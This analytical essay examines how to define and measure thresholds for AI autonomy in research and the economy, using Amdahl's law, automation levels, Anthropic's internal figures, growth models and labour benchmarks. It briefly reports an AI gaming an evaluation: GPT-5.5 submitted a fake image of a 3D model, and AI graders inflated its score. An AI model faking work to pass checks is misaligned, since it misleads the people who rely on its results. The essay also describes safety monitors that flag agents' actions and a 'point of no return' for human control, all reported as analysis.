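The price of computing could rise as AI improves. Dwarkesh Patel has argued that if a single Nvidia H100 chip could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, companies would pay more than $250,000 a year to rent that chip, about 15 times the going rate. Whether AI meets a threshold that requires it to be cheaper than people therefore depends partly on the supply of chips. AI could match engineers and still cost nearly as much as they do until manufacturers had made enough chips to bring the rent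 down.

Two human researchers and a team of Anthropic's AI agents worked on the same safety problem, which was to find out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on the share of a known performance gap it closed. The humans closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of agent work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

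If the two researchers worked 80 hours between them at $200 an hour, they cost $16,000, nearly as much as the agents, for about a quarter of the result. They would have had to earn about $53 an hour to match the agents' cost per percentage point. The comparison somewhat understates the agents' cost, because the $18,000 excludes the time people spent choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a company that wanted to use it would have had to pay for more research.

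## Whether people still set the pace

AI can do its part of a project well and in a hundredth of the time, and the project may still be slow because somebody has to read and approve each result. The autonomy test therefore depends on how much of a project's duration is spent on steps that need people. Those steps can take most of the time even when people do very little of the work.

### Amdahl's law

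The usual way to calculate this is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. His 1967 paper was about how far extra processors could speed up a computer. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research apply the law to AI research.

Suppose people used to do a whole project, and call the time it took 1. AI now takes over a share *p* of the work, measured by the time people spent on it, and does that share *s* times as fast. The AI's part takes *p*/*s*. The people's part still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

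speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of a project's work 100 times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, which makes it about 9.2 times as fast. A project that took 100 days would take about 11, and people's work would fill ten of them. Making the AI faster would hardly help, since those ten days would remain even if it did its 90% instantly.

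The gains grow as the human share shrinks. In this table, AI always works 100 times as fast as people:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up of the whole project | Share of the new total time that people take |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 99% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 96% |
| 90% | 9.2 | 92% |
| 95% | 17 | 84% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% |
| 100% | 100 | none |

If AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people, taking over the first half about doubles the overall pace, and so does taking over the last 1%. If AI's share started at 50% and rose by ten percentage points a year, the overall speed-up would go from about 2 times to 9.2 times over four years, then to 100 times in the fifth.

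A steady rise in ability can therefore produce a late and sudden rise in output. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged how well AI does more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own jobs. They found little evidence that ability surges abruptly on small groups of tasks, and broad, gradual improvement fit the data better. A whole laboratory's output could still jump, because the jump depends on when AI masters the last few tasks, not on how fast it improves at the average one.

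The jump also requires that nothing else is slow. Suppose the chemists in the battery laboratory spend three days planning and interpreting each test, and the rig takes seven to run it. An AI that did the chemists' part instantly and without help would pass the autonomy test, but each coating would still take seven days, down from ten, which is only about 1.4 times as fast.

### Skipping, rearranging and adding human work

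The formula treats the human part as fixed, but people can change it, most simply by skipping some of it. The insurer could have its clerks check only the quarter of Supervised's claims with the most money at stake. A claim would then take an average of three minutes of a clerk's time instead of twelve, so the same clerks could settle four times as many. But they would miss any mistakes Supervised made on the other claims.

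People could also overlap projects, working on a second while agents are busy with the first. This raises the gain only from 9.2 to 10, because someone who must spend ten days on each project can finish at most ten projects in 100 days, however many agents are running.

Larger gains come from redesigning the process so that it needs people less often. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic sells Claude and all of the companies were customers, so the interviews can't show how common such gains are. But the finding is plausible, because a company that adds AI to an unchanged process keeps all of its old waiting time.

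Automation can also add human work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, describes this as the big idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that began in the early 1980s. Its researchers found that automation changes people's work and creates new tasks, rather than simply reducing it. If managing the agents adds five days to the 100-day project, the speed-up falls from 9.2 to 6.3.

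### Grading tasks from AL0 to AL5

Applying Amdahl's law to AI research requires knowing what the work consists of and how much of each part people still do. The O*NET database is too coarse for this. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) lists more than sixty tasks. It divides each of the six stages of AI research into smaller areas. Running experiments, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

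Each task gets a grade from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic later used the same scale, with the labels AL0 to AL5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
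| AL3, "collaborates" | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its own grades quite subjective and warns that the list may go out of date. For instance, AI systems may never need to write a memo summarising results if they communicate in other ways. Automated research may also include tasks that no person does today, or take a form so unlike human research that the list would miss it.

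It is also hard to infer the pace from the grades, because a grade describes who does what, while applying Amdahl's law requires knowing how long it takes. A task can rise from AL3 to AL4 and still wait just as long for approval, and only AL5 removes all or nearly all of that wait.

Human approval matters more on a rival scale. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, grades whole research workflows from L0 to L4 according to who controls the work, who carries it out, who validates it and who answers for it. A system stays at L2 if it carries out a long series of steps but people decide whether to accept the results. It reaches L3 only when it can produce credible results without routine checks at each step. At L4, ordinary research no longer needs people, though institutions may still oversee and audit it. So a system that does nearly all the work and then waits for a person's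 approval could get the second-highest grade from Epoch AI and the middle grade from the survey. A law that required companies to report when their AI "leads" research would start to apply at very different times depending on the scale used.

### Anthropic's grades for its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI R&D that AI performs, how well people and software oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of work Anthropic measured.

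The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic got these figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

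Having Claude grade its own independence takes few resources, so Anthropic can repeat the exercise often. But if Claude tends to overrate its own role, that would skew the grades in every category. Anthropic could check for this by asking researchers to grade a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's grades.

The underlying change may also have been less abrupt than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. If most of the work was near the top of AL3 in February, with people still making a few decisions in each task, a modest improvement would have moved much of it into AL4. For the same reason, the share at AL5 could stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

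### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Yet for about 80% of the time in those sessions, an agent was waiting for a person.

Taken at face value, this means people mostly set the pace. If agents account for only a fifth of a session, making them infinitely fast would make it at most 1.25 times as fast, while instant replies from people would make it five times as fast.

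Hochstein points out, however, that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle engineer. Someone who checks on five agents in turn will leave each one waiting most of the time, but may still be getting as much done as possible. In the 80% figure, an agent that is holding up a whole training run also counts the same as one whose result nobody needs until next week. The figure is good evidence that human attention is scarcer than agents' time at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much faster research would go without the waiting.

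Some other findings support the idea that automation creates new human work. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Part of this increase comes from the company's growth and hiring for non-technical roles, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody.

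Anthropic has also changed whom it hires. Junior employees made up 21% of its technical departments in early 2025 and 14% by the time of the study, and their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. These changes would fit with people giving up the work while still making the decisions about it.

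### Which work still needs people

A much smaller project suggests that AI depends on people most for design. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a language model with about seven billion parameters that two Chinese research institutions built from scratch, with each researcher directing groups of agents. The agents ran the computers, prepared data and carried out quick diagnostic tests. Nine core contributors then rated the agents as more autonomous in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms.

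One of the team's architecture experiments shows why design might be harder to hand over to an agent. The team compared six ways for the model to draw on earlier text, training a test model with each on ten billion tokens. It chose one that matched the standard design's accuracy and processed text faster than any of the others. An agent can run this comparison and pick the best option once someone has specified the options and the measurements, but the comparison can't reveal an option the team hadn't thought of.

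Nine people rating their own project is weak evidence, and building a small model takes less coordination than building the largest ones. The pattern does match OpenAI's results, in which agents did best at monitoring training runs and little of what they wrote was high-level planning. A single company-wide share, such as 26%, averages over these differences.

### Doing, checking and deciding

Pistillo and colleagues split human involvement in AI research into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. Decisions include setting the direction of research and authorising major steps, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. A hypothetical project illustrates how much each part can affect the pace. People used to spend 80 days doing the work, 15 reviewing it and 5 making decisions, and AI is 100 times as fast at any part it takes over.

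| What AI has taken over | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 days | 1 |
| Doing | 20.8 days | 4.8 |
| Doing and checking | 6 days | 17 |
| Doing, checking and deciding | 1 day | 100 |

Once AI carries out the tasks, checking the results becomes the main constraint, although it was less than a sixth of the original work. After AI takes over checking too, decisions take up five of the six days that remain.

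At Anthropic, AI has gone furthest in carrying out the work. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged. In its essay on AI that builds itself, the company wrote that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, and that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up.

Companies are also automating the checking of AI agents' work, and the clearest figures come from safety monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look and passes about 50 to people. Since the software flags one or two records in every thousand, people examine roughly one in every one to two million. Another system checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000.

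These figures concern dangerous behaviour and are little help in judging whether a piece of research is right. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human checking. The result can't show whether the reviewer could replace human checking, because that also depends on how many bugs it would miss that engineers now catch.

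According to Pistillo and colleagues, deciding remains the most human part of research, since people still set the broad direction and approve major steps. There is some evidence that AI is improving at smaller decisions. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

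Anthropic notes that this isn't an even comparison, because it selected moments when the human choice had room for improvement. A model could score 64% on this test and still make worse decisions than researchers over a whole day. The improvement between models is more informative than either score. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation, which is a much narrower decision than what a laboratory should study for the next year.

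### Able to work alone, or allowed to

A company may report that no work is fully autonomous because its AI can't finish any kind of task without help, or because the company insists that a person approve the result, whether or not the approval adds anything. The levels don't distinguish between these cases because they describe what happens in practice. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues had already treated the grade of autonomy as something designers and users choose.

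Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga distinguish the two in a classification of tasks across 923 American occupations. They use one five-point scale for how hard a task is intellectually, another for how difficult it would be to deploy AI for it, and a third for how far regulation restricts AI's use. Renewing a routine prescription might score low on intellectual difficulty but high on regulation, because the law can require a doctor's signature however reliable the AI is. Several language models assigned the ratings, so the ratings are a rough guide to the rules in any particular job. Separate scales are still useful because a better model removes only some of the obstacles.

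A company could measure agents' ability to work alone by having them finish a random sample of tasks without human intervention, then having people judge the results. The agents would work on copies of the company's systems, where mistakes do no harm. To measure how much agents are permitted to do alone, the company could list the actions they may take without approval, such as starting an experiment or changing code that other teams use.

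The difference matters for forecasts because ability depends on building better models, while permission depends on approval rules that a company can change quickly. If its agents were already able to work alone, the late jump that Amdahl's law predicts could follow from a management decision, with no new model and no earlier sign in any benchmark. Conversely, Claude could become able to keep Anthropic's research going alone, and so meet Cotra's condition for adequacy, but that research might still never reach AL5 throughout because Anthropic has no plans to give up meaningful human oversight.

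### Counting tasks, hours or decisions

An autonomy threshold needs a unit of measurement, and the automation levels use tasks. In a report to the governor dated 16 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended making companies report figures similar to Anthropic's, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A shared list of tasks would let regulators compare companies and see which parts of research still depend on people. But companies would need a common way to grade the tasks, and outsiders would have to check the grades. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, partly to monitor such measurements.

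Counting tasks is a poor way to judge pace because one slow task can hold up all the others. Hours spent on each task are closer to what is needed to apply Amdahl's law, which limits the overall speedup according to the share of time taken by work that isn't sped up. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers divide their time, perhaps with time-tracking software. They expect that people might shift towards verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, and these records would show that shift.

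Total working hours can also mislead, because researchers who become ten times as productive may still work forty hours a week. A threshold would have to count human hours per finished project. It would also have to include waiting time, because a ten-minute approval can delay a project by two days if the person who must give it is unavailable. The best measure of pace is therefore the share of a project's duration during which it can't continue without a person. Anthropic's 80% comes close to this, but it covers individual sessions, not whole projects.

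Counting tasks or hours doesn't show who is in control. A committee may take one afternoon to choose which model to train next, yet that choice can commit months of computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore includes measures of how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and of what they permit AI systems to do. A percentage of decisions made by AI would mean little, because an agent makes thousands of trivial decisions in an hour. A list of specific decisions that only people may make is easier to check, but someone also has to check that those people don't simply approve whatever an agent recommends.

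Chan, Padarath and their co-authors also suggest tracking the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Companies can collect these figures relatively easily, but the capital share would also rise if a company bought more computers. Chan and colleagues argue for combining measures because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

The right unit depends on the threshold's purpose. A laboratory's director might make three decisions a year, each taking a day, while agents do everything else. Measured in hours of work, the laboratory would be almost fully autonomous, and a forecaster interested in the speed of research should count it that way. A regulator who wants to know whether a person can still stop a dangerous project would care more about what those three decisions are.

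## Whether a threshold for research is also one for the economy

An AI company could automate all of its own research while farms, hospitals and building sites carried on as before. People who consider automated AI research the most important threshold expect that situation to last a few years at most. If it lasts longer, the economy needs a separate threshold.

### Definitions based on the economy

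In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This leaves a lot to individual judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI meets it by fitting any one of three descriptions:

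- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the change, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

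The first description is a threshold for research and the second is a threshold for production, and a system needs to meet only one of them. The second includes tests of performance, cost and autonomy. The first sets no limit on cost, so a system like Costly could meet it. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that even the short definition was misunderstood by most people who came across it.

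Other definitions use the growth of world output. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes Cotra's definition, which is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. A stricter definition sets the threshold at the first year in which output doubles. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the transition to powerful AI slow if output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

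| Condition on world output | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Recent growth | about 3% |
| Acceleration that Kokotajlo would call noticeable | 9% or more |
| Doubling in four years | 19% |
| Ten times recent growth | about 30% |
| Doubling in one year | 100% |

Because of Cotra's assumption about use, that definition depends on what AI could do. If companies adopted AI slowly, growth could stay at 3% and the AI would still qualify, but nobody could tell from economic statistics that it did.

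### Would world output register the change too late?

Kokotajlo objects that growth is only loosely connected to what matters most about AI, the "point of no return" when people lose most of their ability to reduce its risks. That point could come years before growth accelerates, because capable AI tends to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

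Kokotajlo's example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not accelerate much until around 1850.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano replied that companies will develop products from AI much faster than they did from earlier technologies, so they could deploy each version widely enough to accelerate the economy before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but was not persuaded. Matthew Barnett added in a comment that steam engines, electric power and computers may have slowed growth at first, because businesses had to pay to reorganise around them.

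The reply depends on companies selling their best systems promptly, but Anthropic was already using unreleased models in its research in 2026. Kokotajlo also doesn't need to be right about the order of events, because a government can't rely on growth as a warning if it might accelerate either before or after the point of no return. Growth remains a good measure of whether AI has made the world richer.

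### Weak links

Many economists expect growth to respond slowly even to very capable AI, because most products need many kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In the simplest version of their production function, total output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on of each task:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

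The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is ½, the formula for output *Y* from two tasks becomes 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). With 10 units of each task, output is 5. If AI makes the first task unlimited, 1/*Y*₁ falls to zero and output rises to 10. It can't rise further until somebody does more of the second task.

More generally, suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

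(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is ½, this is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which they put at a third for illustration.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

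The preferred value of σ, which measures how easily tasks substitute for one another, is 0.3. Spread over ten years, a 19% gain in output would add less than two percentage points a year to growth, so AI could take over all cognitive work without meeting any of the growth thresholds. But if σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and the economy can grow without limit by using more of whatever AI does well.

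The evidence favours a low σ. Economists who study how easily machines replace workers mostly estimate elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower still. They also note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it.

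The 19% gain assumes that displaced workers stay idle. Cognitive work accounts for half of all pay in this example, so if everyone who did it moved to the remaining human tasks and was equally productive there, the labour available for those tasks would double. By the same formula, the gain would then be about 48%. That is an upper limit, since few accountants could quickly become electricians, but it shows how much the gain depends on where displaced workers go.

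The calculation also assumes that the set of tasks AI can do stays the same. If AI did 95% of the work by value with infinite productivity, output would rise about 3.6-fold, then grow only as fast as people improved at the other 5%. If AI took over that 5% as well, this limit would disappear. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that AI must remove the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. Jones adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system. This supports Kokotajlo's case against waiting for growth.

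### What economists find when AI also does research

The calculations so far cover AI that produces goods and services. AI that does research could also speed up the invention of better machines, which would then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback at two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the existing trend. With machines everywhere improving as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI can eventually do every task. No economy can have infinite income, so this result means growth accelerates until the model no longer applies.

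For both simulations, the two economists asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year. They call this a "heroic measurement" and describe their numbers as preliminary. By their estimates, if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost. This suggests that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it becomes at a few of them.

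In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will happen earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. The post gives 13% as the growth rate for 2040 in the economists' fastest scenario. The disagreement is partly about the timing of automation, which is an input to the economists' model, so the model's results can't settle it.

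Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find much faster growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Two kinds of feedback drive this: discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if AI takes over tasks fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) compares the two models and notes that they differ on this condition. Bottlenecks slow growth for as long as they last, and economists disagree about how long that will be.

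A capability threshold may not be enough even within research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats computing power as the supply of automated researchers. When AI learns a new research task, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so the supply of labour doesn't grow. Sustained acceleration also requires AI to do the same work with less computing power. A system could therefore pass a performance test for every research task without starting an intelligence explosion, which is a good reason to test speed and use of computing power separately.

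In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out what a laboratory gains when AI improves at tasks it already does. For a small improvement, the gain is proportional to the share of the research budget that goes to machines. If that share is 30%, making the machines 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 3%. The share falls as the machines improve, because the laboratory needs to spend more of its budget on the remaining human work. Since the share differs between fields, the same AI could greatly accelerate software design and barely affect cancer research.

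In a review of AI that could do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect, so if they are right, a research threshold matters to the economy mainly when it leads to automated production.

### From automated research to robots and factories

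People who expect this to happen quickly argue that automated researchers will solve the remaining problems. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of this argument in which robotics may take longer "by default", but millions of automated researchers make a decade of progress in less time and then automate everything else. Cotra's path from research to AI production relies on a similar step, in which AI learns physical skills from far less data. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, soon after it automates AI research.

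In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people have. Patel's forecast therefore depends on automated researchers giving models those abilities.

Robotics offers some early evidence. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems that control robots by their odds of beating an older one, π0. The leader's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in the next three months. In those three months, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots.

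One would expect this if general progress in AI carried over to physical work. It doesn't show that AI did the research behind the improvement, and a ninefold rise in the odds of winning doesn't mean that robots do nine times as much useful work. Playground, which evaluates these systems for developers, also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task. A worker on $24 an hour costs $2 for a five-minute job, so robots could pass the performance test for such jobs and still fail the cost test.

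Control software can be copied at once, but each robot has to be built. If the world had a million capable robots and doubled the number every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion. If robots helped to build robots and the number doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years. The speed of the transition depends heavily on that doubling time, which a test of automated AI research doesn't measure.

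Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing technology, and 80% for producing more chips. But the more likely loops are also slower. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use improved software in its research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

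They also give reasons why even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. Scientists have to run experiments, manufacturers have to create supply chains for specialised materials, and both have to comply with regulations. Data may be another constraint. AI can quickly test a change to a training program, but in biology it may have to wait for slow, expensive and noisy measurements.

Not all of these delays are permanent, because better simulations could replace some experiments and governments can change regulations. The claim that the physical world slows the transition is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much it does so.

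### Ege Erdil's slower forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the slower view against Kokotajlo in a November 2026 discussion on Patel's podcast. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, compared with Kokotajlo's more than 50%. The estimate is lower mainly because Erdil sees too little evidence that AI can improve itself enormously with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as needing large amounts of data to disappear relatively quickly once AI does all the research.

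Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is slow only compared with Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence in 2027. For 2027, Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry and do similar jobs at roughly human speed. If machines could do all work by 2040, the economy would be far ahead of the Jones and Tonetti simulation based on private business. The opening part of Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu is headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". If that referred to full automation, Erdil's forecast date is now much earlier.

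Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities don't differ hugely and that either calls for serious planning. But the difference matters a great deal for defining the economic threshold. On Kokotajlo's view, reaching a research threshold would give perhaps a year or two of warning before the economy changed, while on Erdil's, a company could automate its research and then wait a decade for the computers, data and machines needed to automate the rest.

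### Paid work from beginning to end

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Most of the projects have nothing to do with AI research. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed the index with Scale Labs and describes it in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

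The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. The projects come from 358 freelancers. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

| Best results | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, later record | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% |
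| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% |

American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Even if it had failed all the remaining projects, its success rate would have been 14.6%. The best score therefore rose about sixfold in less than a year, although AI still failed more than four in five projects.

Some of that rise came from the way the Center for AI Safety ran the agents. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, while the average project was worth $600, and a person would still have had to find the acceptable results. Fable 5 may have spent much less than its limit, so we can't tell from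 the automation rate alone whether it was cheaper than freelancers.

Automatic checking did not solve the problem, because AI evaluators gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself.

新智元 also reports that projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software and research, longer tasks are generally harder for AI. A forecaster therefore can't infer what share of architecture or animation projects AI could do from the length of the research tasks it can complete.

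Even office work close to AI research remains difficult for AI models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their own organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%.

### Jobs, output and revenue

National statistics show little sign of a transformation so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks twelve broad indicators, and as of May, seven showed no evidence of a transformation. The lab did find that employment trends in different occupations were related to how much people used AI to automate work, but not to how much they used it as an assistant.

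S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026* surveyed businesses and found that the share reporting that AI had reduced their headcount over the past year was five percentage points higher than the share reporting an increase. That gap counts companies, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated 5% of jobs. The previous survey had found a neutral or slightly positive effect. American unemployment was still only 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

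A change in output would be hard to detect at first. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, productivity in American private business grew by an average of 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. If AI doubled that rate tomorrow, output after a year would be only about 1.2% higher than it would otherwise have been. An ordinary slowdown or a later revision of the data could hide a difference of that size. Growth of 30% a year would be unmistakable, but by then few people would need statistics to notice the change.

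Companies' revenue from AI responds faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers it to benchmarks because it is harder to game. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's revenue from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, mostly because of Anthropic. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year or would slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, 47% more than in the previous quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year, much closer to OpenAI's pace.

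Revenue doesn't reliably show whether AI research has been automated. It can grow rapidly without automated research, as it did in early 2026, when Todd judged that AI was not yet making researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. It can also slow after a company automates its research, because the company may move computers from serving customers to running automated researchers if the research becomes more valuable. In an economy where weak links, the tasks that hold back output, are a strong constraint, AI's share of spending could fall as its work becomes cheap and abundant, as happened with computers.

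Suppose a leading company crossed a research threshold in January 2027, a year in which the AI Futures Project thinks this might happen. Employment and output in the following months would not show whether the economy was about to change, because both Erdil and Kokotajlo would expect little movement so soon. The Remote Labor Index and the robot benchmarks would be more informative. If research gains carried over quickly to other work, the next few models should improve much faster at animation, architecture and handling objects, provided evaluators kept budgets and methods fixed. If the models improved only at code and mathematics, that would support Erdil's view. Neither result would show how long it would take factories to build the robots or hospitals to allow their use.
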